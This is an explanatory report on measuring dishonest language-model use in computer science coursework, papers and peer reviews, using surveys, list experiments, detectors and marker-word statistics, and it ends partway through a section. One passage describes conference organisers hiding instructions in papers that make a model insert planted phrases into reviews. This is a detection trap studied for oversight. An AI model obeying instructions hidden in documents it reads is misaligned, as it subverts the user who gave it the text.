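# Language models and dishonesty in computer science writing: how prevalence is estimated and where the estimates fail

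## What is being counted: use, undisclosed use and forbidden use

Language models are systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that write text in response to instructions. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, students and researchers in computer science have used them to help write coursework, research papers and the peer reviews on which conferences base their decisions. Much of this use is open and within the rules, but some breaks a rule, and some is not disclosed when a teacher or editor would have wanted to know. It is hard to say how common the dishonest use is. Figures for one group of conference reviewers, all under the same ban, range from 1.5% to nearly half. Some of that spread comes from measurement error, and the rest arises because "use of AI" can refer to several different quantities.

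### The texts

Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 students and six instructors for *Relying on LLMs* and report that coursework prose in computer science typically consists of literature reviews, lab reports and papers. Software engineering courses add design documents, project documentation and the occasional essay or reflection. A thesis is the longest form of coursework. One teacher or a small committee usually reads coursework, and few people outside the university see it, which is one reason why evidence about it relies so heavily on asking students.

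Research papers are easier to study because so many are public. In most sciences, researchers give talks at conferences and publish full papers in journals. Computer science conferences review full papers, and publication there is usually final. *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025) advises universities on behalf of the Computing Research Association, which represents computing departments and laboratories. It describes peer-reviewed conferences as the field's primary venue, equal or preferred to journals, and often with acceptance rates below 20%. An accepted conference paper therefore counts as much in hiring and promotion as a journal article does in other fields.

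The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) received 6,538 submissions in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026). The 2026 submissions came from 76,159 authors, and the conference accepted about 27% of the papers.

Peer reviews are the other kind of text at issue. A reviewer reads an assigned paper, scores it and writes an assessment, often a few hundred words long. An area chair then weighs the reviews and recommends a decision to more senior organisers. ICML 2026 had 17,886 reviewers, many of whom were also authors because the conference required qualified authors to review. The same person can therefore be tempted to take shortcuts in both roles, and organisers can punish a bad review by rejecting the reviewer's own paper.

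### What the model did, and who knew

A model's part in a text can be tiny or total. Gray (2025), in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, describes a range that starts with small adjustments for readability and ends with pushing a button to generate a paper. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, divided the range for peer reviews into five levels:

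- a review that a person wrote alone
- a person's review that a model polished for grammar, flow and clarity
- a review that a model expanded from a person's key points
- a review that a model wrote from the paper, the official guidelines and some general advice on reviewing
- a review that a model wrote from just the paper and the guidelines

The polished review is AI-edited text because a person drafted it and a model reworded it. The bottom two are AI-generated text because a model produced the wording first. The middle case is harder to classify. In the samples that Saha and colleagues built, a model expanded key points averaging 163 words into reviews averaging 679. The opinions came from a person, but the model wrote most of the sentences, so a definition based on wording also counts these reviews as AI-generated text.

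*AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) measures editing with an edit ratio. This is the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the original into the edited version, divided by the length of the longer text. If a model replaces three words in a ten-word sentence, the ratio is 0.3. Untouched text gets 0 and fully generated text gets 1 by convention.

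Shan and colleagues found that edited and generated text differ from human writing in different ways. Generated text had a more varied vocabulary than human writing and used words more evenly (higher entropy). Edited text had only a slightly more varied vocabulary than human writing, and its entropy was lower. Such measures distinguished edited text from generated text much better than from human text. A method that finds generated passages by their style may therefore miss a good deal of polishing.

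Undisclosed use is use that the writer does not mention to the reader. It is often proper, because many publishers exempt copy-editing from their disclosure rules. Gray searched Web of Science, a large index of journal articles, and found a visible disclosure in 1,551 of about 2.6 million articles from 2024. That is roughly six in ten thousand, far below the level of use that Gray inferred from vocabulary. Some of the missing disclosures are concealment and others come from authors who polished their English and did not have to disclose it, but the count cannot separate the two.

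Forbidden use breaks the rule in force for that course, venue or task. *LLM Use, Cheating, and Academic Integrity in Software Engineering Education* (de Souza Santos, Destefanis and colleagues, 2026) defines cheating similarly, as behaviour that violates explicit assessment rules or established academic norms. Recorded misconduct is narrower still, because somebody has to notice the breach and report it, and a university or conference has to decide that it happened.

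### One hundred reports

In a hypothetical class, a hundred students each hand in a report. The rules let them polish their own prose with a model, but they may include passages a model wrote only if they say so.

Of 100 students, 40 use no model. Another 40 have a model edit their drafts; 28 of them don't mention this and 12 do, though nobody asked them to. The remaining 20 hand in reports with generated passages, which 8 declare and 12 hide. The university eventually records 3 of those 12 cases as misconduct.

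| Quantity | Reports out of 100 | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|
| Any use | 60 | Every report that a model edited or partly wrote |
| Undisclosed use | 40 | 28 silent polishers and 12 students who hid generated passages |
| AI-generated passages | 20 | Declared and hidden alike |
| Forbidden use | 12 | Hidden generated passages only |
| Misconduct on record | 3 | Breaches that the university established |

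Any figure in the middle column could appear in a headline as "the rate" of AI use in the class. The rate also depends on the denominator. The 12 rule-breakers are 12% of the class but 20% of the students who used a model. Some methods estimate a share of text instead of a share of documents. If all the reports are equally long and a quarter of the text in each of the twenty is generated, only 5% of the words across all the reports are generated.

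Estimates of AI use depend on what is counted. Pangram, a company that sells an AI-text detector, ran it on the reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). It reported that 21% were fully AI-generated and that more than half had some AI involvement.

The figures of 1.5% and nearly half come from ICML 2026, where some reviewers were banned from using models at all. Kim and colleagues report three figures for these reviewers. Organisers had hidden instructions in the papers that would make a model insert particular phrases into its output, and this trap flagged about 1.5% of the reviews. That is a lower bound, because the trap could catch only reviewers who gave the paper to a model and left the planted phrases in the review. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of respondents who had been under the ban admitted to using a model, but the survey counted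 people instead of reviews and left out those the trap had already caught. Pangram's detector classed about 48% of a sample of reviews of papers under the ban as AI-generated or mixed, and that figure includes any mistakes the detector made.

### The same paragraph under different rules

In the invented class, the figure of 12 for forbidden use depends on the course rule. For exactly the same reports, it would be 60 under a total ban and 40 under a rule that students must declare every use.

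Conference rules differ on whether a paper may include a paragraph that a model drafted from an author's notes and the author then checked. NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, allows it in the main track, where the handbook tells authors that they are "welcome to use any tool they wish" for writing, so long as the content is correct and original (NeurIPS, 2026). NeurIPS forbids it in the separate track for position papers, which argue for a viewpoint, because human authors must substantially write the final text there and may use models only for copy-editing and similar peripheral changes (NeurIPS, 2026). ICLR allowed it in 2026 if the authors disclosed it, so the offence there would be failing to disclose or making a false statement, regardless of who chose the words.

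The clearest example is ICML 2026, where random assignment decided whether some reviewers would commit misconduct by polishing a review with a language model. Policy A banned the use of models in reviewing, and Policy B allowed reviewers to polish their reviews with one. The organisers randomly assigned some of the reviewers who had said they would accept either policy. Kim and colleagues report that 1,008 were assigned to Policy A and 912 to Policy B.

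Coursework is also difficult because teachers disagree and often do not say what they want. Lin and colleagues asked six instructors about students who write an outline, or revise one from a model, and then have the model turn it into an essay. One instructor accepted this if the student had substantially revised the outline. Two liked the outlining but rejected the automatic essay. Two others suspected that it was copied work preceded by elaborate prompting. The sixth would accept an essay written entirely by a model if the student handed in the prompts and explained the model's role.

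Students may not know what their teacher allows. De Souza Santos and colleagues surveyed 116 software engineering undergraduates about language model use that the students themselves considered improper. Only 27 said that the courses concerned had set out expectations clearly and explicitly; 62 had received general guidance, and 21 had received none. Some of that use may have been neither clearly allowed nor clearly forbidden. A text's wording alone therefore never shows that its writer was dishonest. A judge also needs to know the rule, what the writer disclosed, and have some idea of what the writer understood the rule to be.

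### Ground truth and the two error rates

Ground truth is certain knowledge of how someone wrote a given text. Prevalence is the share of people or texts in a defined group that has a given property. In the invented class, the prevalence of forbidden use is 12% and the prevalence of any use is 60%. We know these figures only because the example includes the ground truth.

Suppose a detector, a program that scores a single text for signs of model wording, checks the same hundred reports. It flags 2 of the 40 that no model touched, 6 of the 40 that a model edited, and 16 of the 20 with generated passages. The flag rate is 24%, which matches none of the quantities in the table.

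Two further numbers describe how well the detector works. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly flags. The true positive rate is the share of machine-written texts that it correctly flags; the remainder are misses. Both depend on where the edited reports belong:

| Question for the detector | False positive rate | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Did a model contribute at all? | 2 of 40, or 5% | 22 of 60, or 37% |
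| Did a model write any passages? | 8 of 80, or 10% | 16 of 20, or 80% |

The detector's behaviour is identical in both rows. An accuracy figure means little until its author says what happened to the edited texts.

Small error rates also matter more as the number of reviews grows. NeurIPS 2025 had over 75,000 reviews, and Saha and colleagues point out that at that scale a false positive rate of 0.1% could mean 75 wrongful accusations, and a rate of 3% could mean 2,250. These figures are at the upper end because they assume that humans wrote every review, but even a fraction of 2,250 would be many wrongful accusations.

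### Why nobody has the answer key

People write out of sight of whoever grades or reviews them, and the finished file does not show which sentences came from a language model.

People may hide their use of a language model because it broke a rule, or because they fear stigma even though it didn't. Gray discusses evidence that authors dropped certain words in 2024 after researchers publicised them as signs of model writing, while lesser-known signs kept spreading. Those authors may have been concealing their use of models, or they may have learned that the words were bad style. One student interviewed by Lin and colleagues gave the same prompt to several models and combined the best parts of their answers, partly because this slightly lowered the score from AI detectors.

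Such drafts also mix the student's writing with the model's. A student may write an outline, have a model expand it, then cut half and rewrite the ending. Even an honest student might struggle to say what percentage of the result was their own.

Researchers partly address this by using a baseline of texts from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which they treat as human-written. If a detector flags 4 of 1,000 papers from 2019, those four are mistakes, and the estimated false positive rate is 0.4%. Saha and colleagues used 3,499 reviews from 2017 or earlier, and the organisers of the NeurIPS position track used 159 papers from a 2022 conference on fairness and accountability in computing. Gray instead uses the growth in how often certain words appeared in papers between 2016 and 2022 to estimate how common those words would have become without language models.

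Old texts contain no machine writing, so they cannot show how much of it a detector misses. Testers have to generate some. Saha and colleagues had models review the same old papers, and the NeurIPS organisers tested their detector settings on ten position papers written by ChatGPT. The resulting true positive rate is specific to the models and prompts the testers chose, and it may well be too high for students who rework the output until it passes a detector.

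Saha and colleagues warn that their old reviews come from a public dataset that may have been used to train the commercial detectors. If so, the detectors would produce fewer false positives on those reviews than on new human writing.

### Where the evidence comes from

Without ground truth, researchers must rely on what people admit or on evidence in the text. The simplest method is to ask people. In an ordinary survey, they report their own use. In a list experiment, they say only how many items on a list apply to them, and researchers compare the counts from a group whose list includes the sensitive item with those from a group whose list doesn't. Asking can reveal motives and use that leaves no trace in the wording, but the results depend on who answers and how candidly.

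Other methods start from vocabulary. Some researchers track marker words, which are ordinary words that became more frequent after language models came into wide use. Others treat a whole collection as a blend of human and machine word frequencies and estimate the proportions. Both approaches describe collections and can't establish that a particular paper used a language model, since, as Gray notes, people sometimes write like that themselves.

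Detectors score texts one at a time, and the share of texts they flag is the flag rate. Estimating prevalence from the flag rate requires the detector's false positive and false negative rates for the kind of text being tested.

Direct traces include a chatbot's stock phrase that an author forgot to delete, a reference to an article that does not exist, and a phrase that organisers planted through hidden instructions. A trace can be strong evidence about one document, but traces mostly catch careless users. An invented reference is weaker evidence of model use than a planted phrase, because people can make up references without a model. Misconduct records come last in the chain, and their totals depend on how hard an institution looks for misconduct.

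## Surveys and list experiments

### What the big surveys asked

The simplest way to find out how many students use language models is to ask them. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026), a Higher Education Policy Institute report, is the source of the best-known figure for the United Kingdom, 95%. The polling firm Savanta surveyed 1,054 full-time undergraduates in December 2025, and the answers were weighted by gender, year of study and type of institution.

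The 95% figure counts every student who ticked at least one box. The question asked what students had used AI for that academic year, "for any purpose, including your studies, employment, hobbies and so on", and the boxes included Google Translate and YouTube's automatic captions. A student who had only switched on captions would count. Only 56% had used a tool such as ChatGPT to generate text, down from 64% a year earlier.

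Another question, about preparing assessed work, was "which of the following have you ever done?" Of the respondents, 94% ticked at least one use. The most common were having AI explain a concept (61%) and having it summarise an article (49%). A quarter had generated text and edited it before putting it into their work, and 12% had included generated text directly, up from 8% in 2025 and 3% in 2024. Including generated text directly is the closest of these uses to what a teacher might call cheating, but some courses allow it, and "ever" includes students who did it once, for a single paragraph in their first year.

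Other British surveys find much less use. In a YouGov survey of more than 1,000 UK undergraduates, 66% said they ever used AI for their degree. Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* (2026) covers a survey of more than 6,000 students at seven universities in England, Scotland and Northern Ireland, 32% of whom did not use AI for their studies. The surveys recruited students in different ways, but the form of the question probably matters too. Without a checklist to remind them of the time a chatbot explained a proof, students may think only of writing.

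Few surveys report much about computer science in particular. *Students still think they write better than GenAI, but not equally* (Henricksen and Gallagher, 2026) reports a spring 2026 survey of how often students at one American university used generative AI. Of the 329 who answered, 84% used it at least once a week. The figure was 90% among students of computing, data and information science, and 51% in the humanities and arts. But the 90% is 18 of 20 students, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%. The reported answers also include nothing between "never" and "once a week", so a student who uses a chatbot twice a term has no accurate choice.

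### Asking about forbidden use

None of those figures measures how often students break a rule. The survey of 6,000 came closer. Of the students who used AI in their degree, 67% said they would not use it for part or all of an assessment if told not to. Among habitual users, 5.2% admitted using it "most of the time" or "always" when they knew they were not permitted to.

The 67% describes what students say they would do, which is easier to give than an account of what they did, and a third of users did not rule out using AI when told not to. *It is a temptation to get it to do the work…* (Gow and Illingworth, 2026), an earlier account of the same project, reports preliminary results from more than 7,000 responses. More than 10% of students admitted using AI for all or most assessments even if told not to, and a further 20% sometimes did. The two accounts roughly agree on how many students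 are willing to break the rule, but the earlier figure for habitual use is about twice the later 5.2%. Neither account explains the difference, so the 5.2% deserves little weight.

YouGov asked students about particular uses of AI. Among those who used AI for their degree, 5% had created a whole piece of graded work with it and submitted the result unedited, and 12% had created a whole piece and then edited it. Adding the students who had generated sections of graded work brings the total to 23%. Because a third of students never used AI for their degree, the 5% and 23% are equivalent to 3% and 15% of all students. The survey's estimates therefore range from 3% to 23%, depending on which acts are counted and whether the denominator is all students or only those who used AI.

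*Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses* (Delphino, 2025) is the most direct attempt to estimate prevalence in computer science, though it covers program code instead of prose. It surveyed a class of about 120 in Georgia Tech's online master's programme. The survey asked students who had ever generated code with AI how many times they had done so for programming assignments "when it was not allowed by the professor". Of those 40 students, 35% admitted doing so at least once, which is 28% of the 49 valid responses.

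Delphino designed the survey to make cheating easy to admit. It was anonymous and short, and students could answer it entirely by clicking. It first asked whether they knew somebody else who had cheated this way (22% did), then asked how often they had cheated themselves, not whether they had. Two-thirds of the respondents reported feeling neutral or comfortable about the questions, but only one student gave an interview.

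### The students who did not answer

Delphino's class also shows how uncertain non-response can make an estimate. About 14 students admitted forbidden use, and about 71 gave no valid response. The rate for the class would be about 12% if none of those 71 had cheated, and about 71% if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey alone cannot determine where the true rate lies between them. Students who had cheated may have stayed away out of caution, or students who had not may have found the subject boring. Delphino warns against treating the class as representative of computer science students, and presents the study as a test of whether such surveys are feasible.

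Larger surveys have this problem too, though less visibly. A polling company draws on people who have already agreed to take surveys, and can weight their answers to match the student population on gender or year of study. Weighting cannot correct for differences in honesty or AI use between respondents and other students within those groups. The three-point margin of error that Stephenson and Armstrong give for their survey accounts for random sampling error but not for who refused.

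### Shame, and what students say about their peers

Students who do answer may hide their AI use. Alex Kale, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, told The Hechinger Report that students do not want their peers to think them dishonest or unable to do the work. Kale and colleagues suspect that students under-report AI use for this reason. People tend to give answers that make them look good to others and to themselves, even in an anonymous survey, which is called social desirability bias. In a separate online survey by the Chicago team, 98 undergraduates described admitting to AI use as something like admitting that they could not do the work.

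This is evidence of a motive for concealment. It does not measure how much concealment there is. One way to look for it is to ask students about other people, as Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon (2026), in *Impacts of AI in Higher Education*, did between June and September 2026. One of their samples consisted of 1,003 students at four-year American colleges, whom the survey company College Pulse chose to be representative. Whitford (2026), in *Students Say They Don’t Use AI in Harmful Ways, but Peers Do*, reports these results from that sample:

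| Use of AI | Say they do it | Say their peers do it |
|---|---|---|
| Copying answers into assignments with little editing or reflection | 8% | 50% |
| Solving problem sets without taking time to understand the answer | 11% | 49% |
| Drafting essays | 23% | 54% |
| Summarising readings | 39% | 60% |
| Outlining papers or projects | 35% | 50% |
| Explaining difficult concepts | 61% | 58% |

The right-hand column may overstate cheating. Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon think that concealment is "undoubtedly" part of the gap between the two columns, but they also suggest that students overestimate how often their peers cheat. A student may also be reporting the worst thing that any classmate did. Suppose that 8% of students copy answers, and that each student knows the habits of eight classmates picked at random. The chance that at least one of the eight copies answers is 1 − 0.92⁸, or 49%, so the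 gap between 8% and 50% could arise even if every student answered honestly.

Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon object that the two columns match well for some harmless uses. If students said yes whenever one classmate did something, nearly all of them would say that their peers use AI to explain concepts, but only 58% do. The worst-classmate explanation would therefore have to apply to cheating and not to ordinary study, which is possible, since students are more likely to gossip about cheating. The peer figures show that the 8% may be too low, but they cannot replace it. In Delphino's class the gap was reversed, with more students admitting forbidden use (28%) than knowing somebody who had done it (22%).

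Surveys of researchers are open to the same doubts. The 22.5% admission rate among reviewers under the ICML 2026 ban excludes those the trap had caught. Some of the others may have distrusted the promise of anonymity because they knew the organisers had already set one trap. Reviewers who had broken the ban also had more reason to skip the survey. All three effects would make 22.5% an underestimate, by an amount that cannot be determined from the survey.

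### Cheating by whose definition?

Even honest students can give misleading answers to a survey question about cheating, because they must decide for themselves what counts as cheating. Newton (2025), in *How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools?*, surveyed British undergraduates in August 2024. In that survey, 8.87% said they had used AI tools to cheat in the previous 12 months. A slightly larger group, 9.4%, answered that they had used the tools but did not know whether it was cheating.

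Newton then invited students to describe what they had done. One student with dyslexia had used AI to turn their own research notes into a first draft, which they then rewrote, and counted this as cheating. Another had used AI to paraphrase an essay and did not count that as cheating. Students also called several things cheating that many teachers would accept, such as asking AI questions when stuck. Yet 85.3% of the whole sample agreed that they knew their university's rules on AI, a confidence that Newton suspects is misplaced.

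When Stephenson and Armstrong asked students about including generated text directly in assessed work, 12% said they had done it and 15% said it was acceptable. A student in that 15% could break a rule and still truthfully answer no to a question about cheating. In YouGov's survey, by contrast, between 41% and 58% of the students who had created graded work with AI, depending on the exact act, called that use unacceptable, so they seem to have known they were doing something wrong.

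The single student whom Delphino interviewed had used ChatGPT without disclosing it, "mostly because there was no policy".

### How a list experiment works

The wording of survey questions can reduce confusion about the rules, but concealment needs a different remedy, such as a list experiment. This method lets students report cheating without anyone, including the researcher, being able to tell which of them did so.

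The researcher randomly divides students into two groups. One group sees a list of J harmless statements, and the other sees the same list with a sensitive statement added. Each student reports only how many of the statements are true of them.

Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, used four harmless statements with Vietnamese undergraduates, about being on the class management board, getting a top mark in any subject, planning to take summer courses and planning to enrol in a master's degree. The sensitive statement was "You had cheated in assignments or tests by using the ChatGPT". The researcher cannot tell a student who has a top mark, plans to do a master's and has cheated from a board member who has a top mark, plans to take summer courses and has never opened ChatGPT, because both answer "three".

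The groups as wholes do differ. Random assignment means that the harmless statements should be true equally often in both groups, apart from chance. Each cheat in the group with the longer list adds exactly one to that group's total. Prevalence is therefore the difference between the two averages:

prevalence = mean count with J + 1 statements − mean count with J statements

If the averages are 2.31 and 2.22, the difference is 0.09, so the researcher estimates a rate of 9% for the group without anyone confessing individually.

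### The price in precision

Anonymity comes from mixing the sensitive answer with harmless ones, and the mixing adds noise. Students differ in how many harmless statements apply to them, and those differences have nothing to do with cheating. The standard error, which measures how far chance alone is likely to move the estimate, is

standard error = √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the counts in the two groups and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of students. The 95% margin of error is about 1.96 times this.

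Suppose the standard deviation is 1 in both groups. With 500 students in each, the standard error is √(1/500 + 1/500) = 0.063, so the margin of error is about 12 percentage points. An estimate of 9% then has an interval from roughly −3% to 21%, which is consistent with nobody having cheated. If the researcher had asked all 1,000 students directly and 9% had said yes, the margin would have been under two points. With 47,500 students in each group, the list experiment's margin falls to about 1.3 points.

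Direct surveys can give precise estimates of dishonesty, but these may be too low because some students won't admit to it. List experiments make it easier to answer honestly, but their estimates may be too imprecise to use. A single class is far too small for a list experiment, and even a whole computer science department would rarely have enough students for a useful estimate.

### What has to hold

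Nguyen and Goto set out three assumptions: random assignment, no liars and no design effect.

Random assignment makes the two groups comparable on the harmless statements. If the share of students who plan a master's degree, a harmless statement, happens to be 3 percentage points higher in the group with the longer list, the estimate of cheating rises by 3 points. Nguyen and Goto compared the groups on characteristics such as age and gender and found no significant differences. Newton recruited in batches of about 100, opening one version of the survey, closing it and then opening the other. This kept the two versions close in time, but it is less reliable than assigning each student at random, because different people may be online at different hours.

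"No liars" means that students count the sensitive statement when it is true of them. The method protects them only while their total doesn't reveal whether they cheated. The ceiling effect arises when all four harmless statements are true of a student who has cheated. The honest total of five would reveal the cheating, so the student may report four instead. The floor effect arises when none of the harmless statements is true of a student who has cheated. The honest total is then one, and the student may worry that the researcher will guess which statement it refers to. Both effects hide cheating and lower the estimate. A good list avoids them by mixing statements that are true of many people with statements that are true of few.

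Newton let students with seven statements choose any number from 1 to 6 or a single option labelled "0 or 7", so that nobody had to reveal cheating by answering 7. Newton counted every "0 or 7" as zero. Any real sevens among them lower the estimate, but there can't have been many, since only one student with the shorter list reported that all six harmless statements were true.

A design effect occurs when the sensitive statement changes how students answer the harmless ones. A student who finds a statement about cheating in a list about summer courses may become wary and report a low number. If one student in twenty leaves one harmless statement out of the count, the estimate drops by 5 percentage points. To reduce this risk, Newton chose uncontroversial statements, such as one about wearing glasses or contact lenses for reading.

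Careless answers can push the estimate up. Students who click a number at random average 2 when the list has four statements (0 to 4) and 2.5 when it has five (0 to 5). The extra 0.5 is counted as cheating, so if 4% of students answer this way, they add 2 percentage points to the estimate, which is a large error when the true rate is low. Newton's merged option happens to guard against this, because students in both groups choose from seven options.

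Respondents can also misread the task. Newton included a check in which only one statement, "I am a living human being", could be true, so the correct count was 1. In the pilot, many participants answered 5 because the true statement was fifth on the list. Newton did not use the pilot's list data, and reworded the instructions and added an example before the main survey. A survey without such a check might not detect this mistake.

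### Vietnam and the United Kingdom

Nguyen and Goto ran their experiment over four days in May 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release. The 1,386 respondents came from four schools of Thai Nguyen University, including the school of information technology. The students who saw the shorter list then answered a yes-or-no question about whether they had cheated with ChatGPT. Nguyen and Goto describe the rate from the list as "almost threefold" the rate from direct questions, but the figures Newton quotes from their study, 23.7% and 9.6%, give a ratio of about two and a half.

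These students had strong reasons to hide cheating. Their schools reminded them of the penalties at the start of each semester, and repeat offenders could be expelled. The ratio may be smaller where teachers are more relaxed about AI, so it would be a mistake to multiply every direct survey's estimate by two and a half.

Newton's British study, 15 months later, gave similar numbers. The estimate from the lists was 21.9%, against 8.87% from direct questions. Newton recruited students in their second year or above through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and about 620 students saw each version of the main list. The list estimate has a standard error of 6.48 points, which gives an interval from about 9% to 35%. The 13-point gap between the two methods is about twice its standard error, so the British result alone is modest evidence of concealment. It is more convincing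 alongside the Vietnamese result, which also suggests concealment.

Part of the British gap may also come from a difference in answer options rather than from concealment. The direct question let students say that they did not know whether their use was cheating. The list statement, "I used AI tools to cheat on any of my university assessments", did not, so unsure students had to either count it or leave it out. Together, direct confessions and unsure answers come to 18.3%, close to the 21.9% from the list. If most of the unsure students counted the statement as true, concealment explains very little of the gap, but it explains much more if few did. A future study could test this by offering the same two choices under both methods.

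Newton's sample also under-represented students aged 20 or under, who made up 23.5% of the sample but 51.5% of the population. Reweighting by age raised the direct figure only from 8.87% to 9.20%. Science students were somewhat over-represented, but Newton's results do not separate computing from the other sciences.

Converting these rates into numbers of people adds uncertainty. Newton gives a range from about 100,000 to almost 650,000 British students. The lower figure applies the direct rate to about 1.1 million undergraduates beyond their first year. The upper figure applies the indirect rate to all 2.94 million students, including many whom the survey did not sample. For the 1.1 million alone, the indirect rate gives about 240,000.

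### More than 95,000 American students

Igor Chirikov of the University of California, Berkeley, and colleagues published the largest study of the subject in *Science* in May 2026. They analysed survey answers from 95,513 undergraduates at 20 public research universities in the United States in the 2023–24 academic year. About two-thirds of the students had used generative AI, and 37% used it regularly (at least once a month). Among computer science students, 62% were regular users.

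Kapoor, writing for the University of California, reports that at least 9% of the students who used AI had used it to cheat. The figure was 26% among daily users and 7% among monthly users. The researchers asked about cheating indirectly so that students could answer honestly. Two groups of about 47,500 students would give the margin of 1.3 points calculated above, but figures for individual disciplines are less precise because they rest on fewer people.

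Universities' accounts of the study disagree on whether the 9% is of all students or only of those who used AI. Kapoor's account, which comes from Chirikov's own university, says users, and the other figures fit that better. If 9% of all students had cheated with AI, the rate among the two-thirds who used it would be about 13.5%. More than four in ten users used AI less than once a month, and presumably they were no more likely to have cheated than monthly users, 7% of whom had. The average rate among regular users would then have to be at least 19%, which is possible only if daily or near-daily use was already very common among them in early 2024. If the 9% is of users, the average among regular users would have to be only about 11%. In that case, about 6% of all students had cheated with AI.

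Students outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics reported more cheating than students in those fields. The rate was particularly low in biology, at 5%, and computer science was among the fields with a higher rate than biology.

Chan and Brownell (2026), in Times Higher Education's *Why timing matters for research into students’ GenAI misuse*, doubt that these differences between fields reflect honesty. The survey question, as they describe it, asked whether students had submitted AI-generated content as their own work in class, knowing that it might not be allowed. A biology student who pastes a multiple-choice question into ChatGPT and clicks the answer it gives has submitted no generated content, and can truthfully say no. Large biology courses rely heavily on multiple-choice questions. Computer science students hand in code, and business and journalism students hand in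 case analyses and essays, so they would answer yes more often even if they were no more willing to cheat.

This is a serious objection to ranking the disciplines, but it matters less for estimating cheating in written work, because the question covers reports and essays. In computer science, however, the question also covers code. A student who submitted a generated program would give the same answer as one who submitted a generated literature review, so the study cannot show how much of the field's cheating involved prose.

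Chan and Brownell also object that the data were two years old when published. The models of early 2024 were weaker, and in September of that year new reasoning models made many assignments vulnerable that teachers had thought safe. Chan and Brownell call the results "historical data" and advise against using them to set teaching policy. Chirikov largely agrees about the age and told Kapoor that the survey feels as if it comes "from a past life already".

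The data's age matters more for the overall rate than for the link between frequent use and cheating. If one user in ten works with AI every day and cheats at 26%, while everybody else cheats at 7%, the overall rate is about 9%. If half of all users became daily users and each group's cheating rate stayed the same, the overall rate would be 16.5%. But the new daily users may not behave like the old ones. Chirikov notes that frequent use may lead students to cheat, or that students who are inclined to cheat may use the tools more often. In the second case the overall rate would rise less, because many of the new daily users would have no such inclination.

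Chirikov gives another reason for calling the 9% conservative. An indirect question can protect students who know they broke a rule, but it misses those who don't realise they did. Rules varied from course to course, and search engines and grammar checkers had begun to include AI. A student who accepted a grammar tool's offer to rewrite a whole page might not have thought of it as submitting generated work.

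The American estimate is less than half of Newton's 21.9% for the same academic year. The same is true if both studies count only users, which raises Newton's figure to 26.4%. The British interval is wide enough to explain some of the difference, but the wording of the questions probably explains more. Newton's students could count anything they regarded as cheating, including help with a plan or an explanation, while the American question covered only work that students had submitted as their own.

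## Estimates from words that language models overuse

Language models favour certain words. When those words suddenly become more common across thousands of papers, the size of the increase gives some indication of how many authors used a model. This method doesn't rely on authors to admit using one, and it doesn't need machine-written samples. It needs only a large collection of texts that goes back several years before ChatGPT.

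### Excess words

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues developed the method in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2025), using 15.1 million abstracts from PubMed, an index of biomedical research. They took the idea from studies of excess deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic, which compare actual deaths with the number expected from earlier years.

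One estimate starts with the share of abstracts that contain each word at least once. It extends the trend from 2021 to 2022 forward to get the word's expected frequency in 2024, leaving out 2023 because models could already have affected that year's abstracts. If a word had been declining, its expected frequency stays at the 2022 level, which makes an excess harder to find. In 2024, "delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. "Potential", a much more common word, exceeded its expected frequency by 5.2 percentage points, which suggests that a model had processed at least 5.2% of abstracts.

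Words also become popular for reasons unrelated to models. Use of "ebola" jumped in 2015 and "zika" in 2017, and the pandemic brought in dozens of new terms. Kobak and colleagues therefore sorted 900 words with unusual rises between 2013 and 2024 into content words, such as "masks", and style words, such as "intricate", without looking at the year of each rise. The pandemic words were almost all content words. Of the 454 excess words in 2024, 379 were style words, and two-thirds of those were verbs. New research topics would not explain a sudden rise in "showcasing", so they used only the style words as markers.

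Kobak and colleagues then counted abstracts that contained at least one of 291 rarer marker words. The share was 13.6 percentage points higher than expected. A separate set of ten common words, including "across", "crucial" and "insights", gave a gap of 13.4 points. They averaged the two and concluded that models had processed at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts in 2024. The agreement is reassuring because the sets share no words, although the researchers had adjusted the ten-word set by hand to make its gap as large as possible.

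### From a gap to a bound

The gap misses assisted abstracts that contain no marker word and those that would have contained one without assistance. *Most Biomedical Publications Show Signs of LLM-Assisted Writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) corrects for the second group with simple algebra.

Let q be the observed share of texts that contain a marker word, and p the share expected if people had written everything themselves. Let r be the share among texts that a model helped to write, and b the proportion of all texts that had such help. The observed share is then a mixture of the two groups:

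q = (1 − b)p + br

Solving for b gives

b = (q − p)/(r − p)

Counting supplies q, and the earlier trend supplies p. Nobody can observe r directly, because nobody knows which texts had help. Some researchers estimate it by having models generate samples, but Holzwarth and colleagues simply note that r cannot exceed 1. Setting r to 1 makes the denominator as large as possible, and therefore b as small as possible:

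b ≥ (q − p)/(1 − p)

The word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025, when the earlier trend predicted 33%. The gap is 17 points, but the lower bound on the share of abstracts edited by a model is 0.17/0.67, or 25%. The bound is higher than the gap because a third of abstracts would have contained "these" anyway, and the count does not change when a model edits one of those.

Even 25% may be far too low, because many assisted abstracts do not contain "these". Holzwarth and colleagues' final estimate for abstracts that month is 68%. If that is right, the equation implies that "these" appeared in only about 58% of the assisted abstracts.

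### Pooling words

The solution is to count texts that contain any word from a larger set. Suppose that a model helped with half of all abstracts. Each marker word appears in 10% of human abstracts and 30% of assisted ones, independently of the other markers. The true value of b is 50%, and the bound depends on how many words the researcher pools:

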